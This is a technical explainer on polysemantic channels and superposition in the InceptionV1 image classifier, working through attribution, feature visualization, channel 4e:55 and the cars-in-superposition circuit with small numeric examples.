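# Polysemantic channels and superposition in convolutional image classifiers

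## Channels, features and attribution in an image network

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "Labrador retriever" or "fireboat". It computes these scores through layers of detectors, called channels. To understand why the network chose a label, people often ask which channels contributed most to it. The answer is easy to interpret if each channel responds to one kind of thing. Many channels in InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, do this, including channels for curves, fur and dog heads. But one channel responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic. Their leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

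Observing that single channels are polysemantic doesn't establish superposition, which is a hypothesis about a whole layer. After a description of what a channel computes, a two-channel example shows why.

### A grid of activation vectors

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one grid into another, with many more numbers at each position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures the result as a cube whose width and height are positions in the image and whose depth is the channels. The channel values at one position form that position's activation vector, and the values of one channel across all positions form a map of where in the image that channel's detector responded. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and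 colleagues, 2019) explains that an activation vector in InceptionV1 may have 512 entries, and that the network runs each detector hundreds of times per image, once for every overlapping patch.

The value of channel $c$ at position $(x,y)$ is

$$a_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_c(i,j,k)\,a_k(x+i,\,y+j)\Big).$$

Here $k$ runs over the channels of the previous layer, and $i$ and $j$ run over a small window, say 3 by 3 positions. The weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ are learned in training, and the ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero. The weights don't depend on $x$ or $y$, so a channel is one detector that the layer applies at every position.

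With a 1 by 1 window, the sum involves only the channels at a single position. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through the same arithmetic for a simple layer without positions. Multiplying the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 by the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and adding the products gives an output of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another unit in their example has only negative weights, so its sum is negative and its output is zero.

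Researchers disagree about what "neuron" means, as Feucht and Bau note. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses it for one channel's value at one position. The Circuits articles, a series on the inner workings of InceptionV1 that began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), use it for the whole channel. The Circuits usage suits the study of weights, because a channel has the same weights everywhere in the image. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a neuron's input weights as an array of width, height and input channels, with no image position in it. "Channel" avoids the ambiguity. A label such as 4e:55 means channel 55 of the layer mixed4e.

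### InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented the network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet. It won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which the network sorts into 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The network has 22 layers with weights, or 27 counting the pooling layers, which shrink the grid.

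The Circuits articles group these into larger blocks. The first three are ordinary convolutions (conv2d0 to conv2d2), and the next nine are "inception modules" (mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b). *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a module as running four branches in parallel on the same input, with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a 3×3 max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each window), and stacking their outputs. The channels of mixed4e therefore come from different branches.

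Large filters over many channels need many weights. A 5×5 filter that reads 400 channels needs 10,000 weights for every channel it produces. If a 1×1 convolution first reduces the 400 channels to 20, the 5×5 filter needs only 500. The 1×1 convolution adds 8,000 weights, but all the 5×5 filters in the branch share them. InceptionV1 has these 1×1 bottlenecks, each with its own ReLU, before its 3×3 and 5×5 filters.

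Voss and colleagues report that bottleneck channels are often polysemantic, since they compress so much information, and that it can be more useful to skip them when reading weights. This is done by multiplying the weights on either side of the bottleneck and treating the product as a direct connection from the wide layer before it. The method ignores a ReLU, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, though that usually seems harmless. However, multiplying the weights can hide a strong influence. Voss and colleagues describe a channel in mixed3b that responds to object boundaries. Some channels two layers back excite it in one context and inhibit it in another, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights.

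Carter and colleagues find that the layers represent textures and simple patterns around mixed3b. The deeper layer mixed4c represents eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share, and the still deeper mixed5b represents features close to the classes themselves. Sand and water, for example, are separate in mixed4c, where both count towards "sandbar", but are fused in mixed5b.

### Features and the channels that carry them

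A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues propose that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's channels. This is one of three claims they call speculative. A direction's value at a given position is the weighted sum of the channels' values there. A single channel is a direction with only one nonzero weight.

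Features do not necessarily line up with channels. An earlier paper by Szegedy and others found random directions as meaningful as single channels, whereas Bau, Zhou and others found single channels interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* falls between the two, reporting that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than channels do. One plausible reason is that the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives the channel axes a role in the computation that other directions lack.

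Features in successive layers, together with the weights that connect them, form a circuit. The curve detectors in mixed3b are a clear example. Each receives positive weights from earlier curve detectors of similar orientation, and these weights are arranged along a curve. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Channels for circles and spirals in later layers take input from the curve detectors.

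A monosemantic, or pure, channel responds to only one feature. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the curve channels of mixed3b as monosemantic, meaning that they have no meaningful secondary function. The paper doesn't count weak responses to straight edges and angles as evidence against this, since an edge is close to a very flat curve. It doesn't claim to have excluded a rare second use.

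A multifaceted channel responds to several cases that look different. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and later channels that respond to both. Channel 5a:9 responds to various kinds of balls. In both examples, the cases belong to one concept. A multifaceted channel is polysemantic if its cases are unrelated, such as cats and cars. Whether cases are unrelated is a human judgement, and nothing in the weights marks the boundary. The judgement is easy for balls and for cats and cars, but two careful people might disagree about other channels.

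To find out what a channel responds to, researchers start with dataset examples, which are real images that activate it. The strongest examples alone can mislead. Many of those for the curve channel 3b:379 show clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled images at all activation strengths, and one of them sorted more than 800 by hand without seeing the activations. The channel responded strongly to clear curves and more weakly to curves that were too flat or at the wrong angle. It fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly, so a second subject that activated it only slightly would never appear among its top images.

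Feature visualization makes an image instead of searching for one. An optimizer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a channel or direction. This helps separate what causes the response from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. The optimizer needs constraints, such as small random shifts of the image at each step, or it produces noisy patterns that no photograph contains. It also tends to produce a single extreme example, which may show only one of the subjects a polysemantic channel responds to. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by optimizing several images at once and rewarding differences between them.

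### Overlapping directions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines superposition by two conditions. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder, meaning any procedure that maps the activation vector back to the features, must be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. The case of interest is when the recoverable features outnumber the layer's dimensions. Neither condition depends on what a single channel responds to, and Shi and colleagues made that choice because of the following example.

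A layer with two channels might represent two features, fur and water. If channel 1 carries fur and channel 2 carries water, both channels are monosemantic. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes fur the direction (0.71, 0.71) and water the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The activation vector at any position is the fur strength times the fur direction plus the water strength times the water direction.

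| At this position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Read along fur | Read along water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur at strength 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Water at strength 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.71 | 2.12 | 2 | 1 |

Both channels now respond to both features. Channel 2 would look polysemantic by itself, since it rises for either fur or water. But the two directions are still at right angles, and the last two columns recover both strengths exactly. The two features occupy two dimensions, and nothing is in superposition. The mixing comes from the choice of axes, and rotating back removes it.

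The example requires channel values that can be negative, because two directions with no negative entries are at right angles only if no channel has a nonzero entry in both. It therefore describes a layer before its ReLU, or values measured relative to each channel's average.

If we add a third feature, brick, along the direction (1, 0), it overlaps with both fur and water, because two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. A position with only brick, at strength 1, has the activation vector (1, 0), and reading along the fur direction gives 0.71 although there is no fur. This false signal is called interference. If only one feature is present at a time, a decoder can still tell the three apart, because their vectors point in different directions. If features co-occur, it may fail. For example, water at strength 1 plus brick at strength 1.41 gives (0.71, 0.71), which is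 also the vector of fur at strength 1, so no decoder can separate the two cases. Whether sharing dimensions is useful therefore depends on how rarely features occur together.

In wide layers the unavoidable overlap can be small. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but, as Olah and colleagues point out, for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A standard lower bound that Shi and colleagues give shows the scale. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

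$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

For 1,024 features in 512 channels, this lower bound is about 0.03, compared with 0.71 for brick and fur. The value in a trained network may be much higher.

If a layer represents more features than it has channels, some channels must help represent several features. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic channels, but a layer can have polysemantic channels without superposition. To show superposition in a trained network, researchers must identify both the features and their directions, neither of which is known in advance.

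### Crediting a decision to channels

Attribution methods divide up the credit for an output among parts of the network. There are many, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* concedes that probably none of them is quite right. The simple method it uses takes a channel's activation at a position and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the output would rise if that activation rose. The output is usually a class's logit, its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Adding up over positions gives the channel attribution:

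$$A_c = \sum_{x,y} a_c(x,y)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{logit}}{\partial a_c(x,y)}.$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, left and right, with these invented values:

| | Activation, left | Gradient, left | Activation, right | Gradient, right | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| Channel 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −0.25 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Channel 1 has an attribution of zero on the right because it isn't active there, whatever its gradient. Channel 2 supports the class on the left and counts against it on the right, but its overall score of 1 doesn't show this difference. Adding the same four products by position instead of by channel gives 3.5 for the left and −1 for the right, with the same total of 2.5.

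For mixed5b, the method treats the later computation exactly, because the logits depend linearly on that layer's activations. For earlier layers, it uses a linear approximation of all later computation around the current image. Max pooling also makes the gradients noisy, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and Carter and colleagues smooth the gradient of the pooling step.

The formula works for any direction, not only for channels, and the choice of directions changes how the contribution to the logit is divided. At the earlier position with both fur and water, the activation vector was (0.71, 2.12). If the logit rises by 1 per unit of channel 2 and doesn't depend on channel 1, channel attribution assigns the whole 2.12 to channel 2, while attribution to the two feature directions assigns 1.41 to fur and 0.71 to water. Both methods give the correct total, but the channel score doesn't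 show how much fur and water each contributed, because channel 2 rises for both. Splitting the score requires knowing the feature directions, which were given in this example. In a real network, someone has to estimate them, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set.

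## One channel for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

Channel 4e:55 is the usual example of a polysemantic channel. *Feature Visualization* presented it in 2017 as one of several that "represent strange mixtures of ideas", and Olah and colleagues returned to it in 2020. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) still introduces polysemanticity with cat faces and car fronts. The evidence for the channel's mixed response is mostly pictures, so its strength depends a good deal on how researchers made them.

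### Getting several images out of one channel

An optimizer that starts from noise usually arrives at the same image every time, even for a mixed channel. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) addressed this by starting from averaged photographs instead. They worked on a variant of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. For a class such as "bell pepper", they took all the training photographs, about 1,300, and recorded each one's activations in a late layer. They reduced these activations to two dimensions and sorted the photographs into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimizer from the resulting blurred image. For a channel or unit inside the network, which has no class of its own, they used the 1,000 validation photographs that activated it most.

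The images for the "grocery store" unit showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. These look different but belong to one concept. A unit in a hidden layer was harder to classify. Its image seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might stand for "something underwater". They couldn't tell whether the unit was a true amalgam or their clusters had failed to separate the animals, and two further methods that trace an activation back to the pixels didn't resolve the question. The method also can't show how many facets a unit has, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance.

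*Feature Visualization* does without clusters and relies on its reward for differences within a batch of images. To compare the images, the method computes a Gram matrix for each one, a table with an entry for every pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y).$$

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions. Because the sum runs over the whole image, the table records which textures and parts occur together but not where they are. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images $p$ and $q$ in the batch and counts similarity as a penalty:

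$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^{(p)})\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G^{(q)})}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G^{(p)})\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G^{(q)})\rVert}.$$

Here vec turns a table into one long list, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. The optimizer maximizes this term together with the activation of the target channel.

An invented example uses a layer with two channels, fur and metal, and two positions. Image A has fur at strengths 2 and 1 and no metal, so the only nonzero entry in its table is fur with fur, which is 4 + 1 = 5. Image B has the same fur with the positions swapped. Its table is identical to A's, so the cosine is 1 and the pair scores −2 (the sum counts each pair twice). Image C has metal at strengths 2 and 1 and no fur. The only nonzero entry in its table is metal with metal, so its cosine with A is 0 and that pair scores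 0. Replacing fur with metal therefore raises the score, but moving the fur does not. If the target channel responds only to fur, the replacement lowers its activation. If it responds equally well to metal, its activation stays the same, and the batch splits into fur images and metal images.

The batch for 4e:55 contains cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* describes the channel as responding to two types of animal faces and to car bodies, and prints dataset examples next to the optimized images. The later list from Olah and colleagues is cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which omits the foxes and adds the legs. Neither article explains the difference, or reports how many photographs fall into each group or how strongly the channel responds to them. The count of three comes from interpreting a set of images, and another batch might have suggested two or four. But both lists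 include cats and cars, which is enough to support calling the channel polysemantic.

*Feature Visualization* describes two problems with the diversity term. Pushing the images to differ can introduce things unrelated to the channel, such as stray eyes. It can also divide the facets unnaturally. For the channel that responds to balls, it didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. An odd object in one optimized image is therefore weak evidence that the channel responds to that object, unless photographs of it also activate the channel.

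### Could cats and cars share a property?

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the channel responds to a single property shared by cats and cars, because the optimizer draws the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Their argument relies on the premise that anything in the finished image is there because it made the channel fire more, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) argues for a different group of channels. If a shared property drove the response, the optimizer would draw that property rather than whiskers in one image and a polished bonnet in another.

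In some other channels, the same method reveals a property that the images share. Channel 3a:136 responds where a finely textured area meets a smooth one, and every image in its diverse batch shows this contrast. Channel 4a:143 is closer to the disputed case, because its dataset examples include dogs and a spoon, which seem as unrelated as cats and cars. Its ordinary visualization looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The diverse batch includes images without eyes and one with edges curving the other way, which suggests that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples are consistent with this, since the spoon resembles dog fur in texture and colour.

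Neither article tests a specific property that the images activating 4e:55 might share. A face-like layout could account for the cats, foxes and car fronts, since two headlights and a grille make a rough face, but not for the legs. Testing this properly would require checking whether the channel responds to other face-like objects. Without such tests, the argument against a shared property is good for any property a person would notice in the images, but weaker for those a person would miss.

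### What the curve detectors had and this channel lacks

Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors in mixed3b and recommend the list as a general toolkit. The two articles give only two of the seven for channel 4e:55.

| Kind of evidence | Curve detectors | 4e:55 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images reliably contain curves | Yes, with the diversity term |
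| Dataset examples | Strong responses go with clear curves, moderate ones with poorer curves | Yes, without a breakdown by strength |
| Synthetic examples | Artificial curves activate the channel near the expected angle; straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly | No |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector stops firing and the next one starts | No |
| Feature implementation | The input weights contain a readable method for detecting curves | No |
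| Feature use | Later channels use the detectors for circles, spirals and 3D curvature | No |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that a person sets by hand largely reproduce the behaviour | No |

The evidence for curves is also more detailed within each row. In *Curve Detectors*, simple drawings of curves raised the channels' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. For channel 3b:379, the researchers also weighted each activation by how often it occurs, and found that clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's average output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then rebuilt the curve-detection algorithm as an artificial network that people can read.

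Channel 4e:55 is less under-studied than this makes it look, because showing that a channel is polysemantic requires only two unrelated uses, while showing that it is pure requires a long search of the data to rule out a second use. Olah and colleagues consider feature visualization and dataset examples "already quite a strong argument" when combined, since feature visualization shows what causes the channel to activate and dataset examples show how it responds to real photographs. Joint tuning would make little sense here, because cats and cars are not rotated versions of each other.

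The missing evidence in the two rows about weights matters most. If whisker detectors and car-part detectors fed 4e:55 through separate sets of weights, that would support separate causes without relying on anyone's interpretation of an image. If later cat channels and later car channels both drew on 4e:55, that would show that the network uses it for two purposes. Olah and colleagues say that researchers can reason about the circuits of such channels "to some extent", but they show no circuit for this one.

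### Dog heads facing left and right

For comparison, Olah and colleagues diagram the circuit for a channel that responds to dog heads in any pose. The separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads mirror each other over three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. A later channel takes positive input from both, a pattern they call "unioning over cases".

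The positions of the weights matter too. Channels that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the two areas of positive weights extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts from both pathways meet at one point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this more elaborate solution, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They mention that more direct routes also carry information about dog parts to the later channels, so the two pathways are only part of the mechanism.

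A channel that responds to cat faces and car fronts could have much the same wiring as one that responds to left-facing and right-facing dogs, with positive weights from two sets of detectors. The two channels differ in how later channels can use them, not just in whether their cases have a common name. A later channel for a dog breed can use the combined signal directly, because a left-facing and a right-facing dog are equally good evidence of a dog. A later channel for cars needs other inputs besides 4e:55 to distinguish cars from cats.

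Channel 4e:55 alone is no more evidence for superposition than for a mere mixing of axes. Olah and colleagues' main evidence for superposition is a car feature that the network spreads over channels for dogs.

### When the strongest examples mislead

Dataset examples come from a particular dataset and are usually the ones that activate a channel most strongly, so the meaning they suggest can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model, suggested a clear but different meaning in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling documents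 and business cards out of bags and pockets.

The neuron was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 random neurons. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions gave similar results, with patterns in 82% of their sets. Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

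Image networks have a milder version of the problem. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), the nine photographs that most strongly activate one channel all show human faces, but the channel also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another channel responds to flowers, but none of its top nine photographs contains any.

The illusion makes a mixed unit look pure, so it may have hidden a fourth or fifth group of images that activate 4e:55, but it gives no reason to doubt that the channel responds to cars. The result for random directions is a bigger problem, because it means that neat groups among the top examples don't show that the network treats the channel as a meaningful unit. We would expect the same panel of cats and cars from an axis that happens to lie between a cat direction and a car direction.

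The remedy in both fields is wider sampling. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Researchers studying image networks sample activations at all strengths, as *Curve Detectors* did with its 800 hand-sorted images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) checks that the directions it finds are interpretable across the whole range of activation. Neither article on 4e:55 reports this kind of sampling, although existing techniques would be enough to do it.

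### How reliable is feature visualization?

The argument against a shared property rests on optimized images, which can be misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes networks built to produce false visualizations. One construction adds a small circuit to InceptionV1 that combines an existing unit for feathers, an existing unit for donuts, and a new classifier that tells photographs from optimizer images. For photographs, the circuit passes on the feather signal and suppresses the donut signal, and for optimizer images it does the reverse. The resulting unit responds to feathers in ordinary use, but its visualization shows a donut. Manipulating the entire last layer in this way lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

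A second construction needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive below that level and take over above it. This gave all 512 units of a layer in ResNet-50, another image classifier, almost the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

Nobody tampered with 4e:55 in this way, and Geirhos and colleagues offer the constructions as a proof of concept. Their test of the unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. They visualized the class units in the last layer, whose correct meaning is known, and fed the images back through the network. If a visualization of a class explains how the network recognizes photographs of that class, the two should activate similar units in the network. The researchers scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs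 of different classes score 0. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a cat visualization was about as similar to a cat photograph as a photograph of a pizza would be.

This weakens the causal argument. The whiskers in an optimized image do raise the activation of 4e:55, but that doesn't show that whiskers in a photograph do so by the same route. The test covered only class units, so it is unknown whether the same problem affects the images for 4e:55.

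Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its activation on a new image. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method using the two inputs can guarantee a smaller error, because some other network has the same two extremes and behaves differently everywhere else. Better guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as constant ones. A diverse batch adds a few more known points, but these barely constrain an unrestricted function.

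A natural reply is that hardly anyone uses the optimized images alone. *Curve Detectors* raises the same worry, that a channel might behave differently on less extreme inputs, and addresses it by studying ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualizations to explore, always together with dataset examples, and not to confirm a hypothesis. They add that even dataset examples can be manipulated. Photographs can show that 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so that claim doesn't depend on the optimizer. But the claim that no common property lies behind the two responses depends almost entirely on the optimized images, and is closer to a well-supported hypothesis than to a finding.

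### Unrelated to whom?

Even with perfect images, someone would still have to judge whether cats and cars are unrelated, and such judgements have been wrong before. Channel 4a:406 appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had a confusing second response at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that the channel responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so a tilted circle explains the whole pattern. *Curve Detectors* gives this as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* accepts a more general form of the worry, that "the concept may not be one you understand".

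Experiments cannot rule out a property that nobody has thought of, but such a property explains nothing until someone specifies it, and then its predictions can be tested. The tilted circle was convincing because it accounted for the responses at all three angles. "Something underwater" would gain support if the unit also responded to coral and sunken ships. So far, nobody has derived a prediction from a hidden property shared by cats and cars.

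The question also matters less for explaining a classifier's decisions than it might seem. To explain why the network labelled a photograph "tabby cat", someone needs to know whether 4e:55 responded to a cat or to the car parked behind it. They can't determine this from the activation, whether or not cats and cars share some property that people have no word for.

### Twenty-five connections behind one weight

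The same ambiguity affects anyone who reads a network's weights. Between two pure channels, a weight has a plain interpretation: a positive weight from a wheel channel to a car channel means that wheels count as evidence for a car. Olah and colleagues point out what happens if both channels have five meanings. Each meaning of the first may matter to each meaning of the second, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 connections, and the network has a single weight for all of them. (In a convolution it has one weight for each position in the window, but each of those serves all 25 as well.)

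The weight can't be split into 25 parts, because the later channel receives only the product of the weight and the activation. Suppose 4e:55 has a weight of 0.5 to a later car channel, and an activation of 4 for either a cat face or a car front. It adds 2 to the car channel in both cases, which is useful for a car front but is an error for a cat that the network has to correct elsewhere. A channel that responds only to cats, with an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.5, would cancel the error exactly. A researcher who looked only at that second weight might conclude that the network treats cats as evidence against cars, when the weight is there to cancel the error from 4e:55.

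To understand one weight, one therefore has to know the other weights into the same channel and which meanings tend to occur together. Longer paths are harder to understand, because three channels in a row with five meanings each allow 125 combinations. Many of these may have no role in the computation, but one can't tell which from the weights. For this reason, Olah and colleagues call polysemantic channels a major challenge for the study of circuits. They see two possible solutions, which are to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with pure features or to train networks that don't mix features.

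## A car detector spread over dog channels

The circuit that Olah and colleagues call "Cars in Superposition" runs through three successive layers, mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. One channel in mixed4c detects cars, but mixed4d has no pure car channel, and the car signal goes to several channels there that mainly detect dogs. This circuit is a better clue to why networks mix features than 4e:55, where only the finished mixture is visible, because one can compare the layers before and after the mixing.

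### Building a car from its parts

The car channel is 4c:447. The diagram from Olah and colleagues links it to channels 237, 373 and 491 in mixed4b. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes the car channel as a combination of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

The arrangement of the weights matters as much as their size. The car channel has positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom. In an invented example, the window weights from top to bottom are 1, 0 and −0.5, and the wheel weights are −0.5, 0 and 1. A car with windows at strength 2 above wheels at strength 2 gives 2 + 2 = 4. If the car is upside down, the sum is −1 − 1 = −2, and the ReLU turns it into zero. A channel can therefore require parts to be in a particular layout.

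*Visualizing Weights* describes another way to read such a channel. It treats all the input weights at one position in the grid as a direction in the previous layer, and optimizes an image for that direction. For a car channel, this produces windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The method suits pure channels better than mixed ones, because it produces only one image per position, even when the weights there combine two unrelated features.

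We therefore know something about how 4c:447 detects cars, but not about how 4e:55 does. We are less certain that 4c:447 is pure. Olah and colleagues call it a "pure neuron", but they don't report searching for rare second uses the way they did for the curve detectors.

### Multiplying out the bottleneck

Many connections between these layers pass through a 1×1 bottleneck, so reading them means multiplying the weights on either side of it. If $u_{b,k}$ is the weight from wide channel $k$ to bottleneck channel $b$, and $v_b(i,j)$ is the weight from there to the output channel at relative position $(i,j)$, the multiplied-out weight is

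$$W_k(i,j) = \sum_b v_b(i,j)\,u_{b,k}.$$

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* treats the two steps as a factorization of a single large array of weights and displays their product. For channels in the pooling branch, it repeats the weight over the whole area the pooling covers. *Visualizing Weights* usually gets the same kind of product by computing gradients through the network, after removing each nonlinear step or replacing it with the closest linear one.

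The formula leaves out the ReLU after the 1×1 convolution, which can matter for a connection from a car channel to a dog channel. Suppose the car channel feeds bottleneck channels A and B with weights 0.5 and −0.4, and the dog channel reads them with weights 0.6 and 0.5. The multiplied-out weight is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so a car channel activation of 4 would add 0.4 to the dog channel by this formula.

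If only the car is present, A becomes 2 and adds 1.2 to the dog channel. B would become −1.6, but the ReLU sets it to zero, so the real effect is 1.2, three times the prediction. If a dog's fur has already raised B to 3, the car lowers B to 1.4, which takes 0.8 away from the dog channel. The net effect is 0.4, as predicted. So in this example the multiplied-out weight is accurate when a dog is also present but wrong for a car alone, which is the case superposition is supposed to handle well.

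Ignoring the ReLU may make little difference in the real circuit, but the weights alone can't establish how strongly a dog channel responds to a car. Measuring that response requires running the network on photographs of cars.

### A pure channel that the next layer mixes

The diagram shows three of the receiving channels in mixed4d: 241, 277 and 417. Olah and colleagues say these channels "seem to primarily be doing something else" and identify them as dog detectors.

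4c:447 separates cars from dogs, and the mixing comes in a later layer. Olah and colleagues use this order to argue against one explanation of polysemantic channels, that detecting cars and detecting dogs are so intertwined that a network could hardly do one without the other. Mixed channels would then be difficult to avoid. They conclude instead that polysemantic channels are "in some sense, deliberate".

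That conclusion claims both that nothing forced the network to mix cars with dogs and that mixing them helped. The pure channel is good evidence for the first claim. Training changes weights to reduce error on the training images, so a mixture might persist because it frees a channel for something else, or because it does too little harm for training to remove it. The order of the layers is consistent with either explanation.

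The network's layout supports part of the argument. Every later layer receives the image only through mixed4d, and InceptionV1 has to distinguish sports cars from minivans, so mixed4d must carry information about cars. If it has no pure car channel, several channels must carry that information together. But these need not be dog channels, because later layers could reconstruct a car from wheels, windows and shiny metal. The claim about dogs depends on the weights from 4c:447 and on the labels for the receiving channels, which come largely from feature visualization.

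Olah and colleagues think the network gains channels for more important tasks. It has to distinguish over a hundred kinds of dog in ImageNet, so it has many dog channels, and most photographs of cars contain no dog. Olah suggests in his talk that pure channels represent especially important and common features, while rarer or less important features share channels. Cars would then be important enough for their own channel in mixed4c but not one layer later, and the essay doesn't explain what changed.

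### Two readouts from four channels

Suppose four channels in mixed4d detect the heads of terriers, spaniels, huskies and poodles, respectively. The terrier direction is (1, 0, 0, 0). The network then adds a car feature, spread evenly over the same channels along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both directions have length one, and the four channels now represent five features.

A later channel reads each feature as a weighted sum along its direction, and can subtract a constant, here 2, before its ReLU.

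| At this position | Activation vector | Terrier sum | Car sum | Terrier after subtracting 2 | Car after subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier at strength 4 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Car at strength 4 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | (6, 2, 2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

A terrier alone produces a false car signal of 2, and a car alone produces a false terrier signal of 2. Subtracting 2 removes both errors but also weakens the true signals. When a terrier and a car appear together, each readout is 4, twice what it should be. Olah and colleagues therefore say that the network can retrieve the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

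In this example, a later channel could use negative weights to keep the car from affecting the terrier readout. Channel 1 minus the average of the other three gives 4 for the terrier alone, 2 − 2 = 0 for the car alone, and 6 − 2 = 4 for both at the same position. But with these weights, other dogs reduce the readout. A terrier and a husky, each at strength 4, give (4, 0, 4, 0) and a terrier readout of about 2.7. No decoder can distinguish a car at strength 4 from all four kinds of dog at strength 2, since both give (2, 2, 2, 2). Four breeds at one position should be very rare, so this ambiguity would have little effect on the network's performance. How much interference matters thus depends on the next layer's weights as well as on which features occur together.

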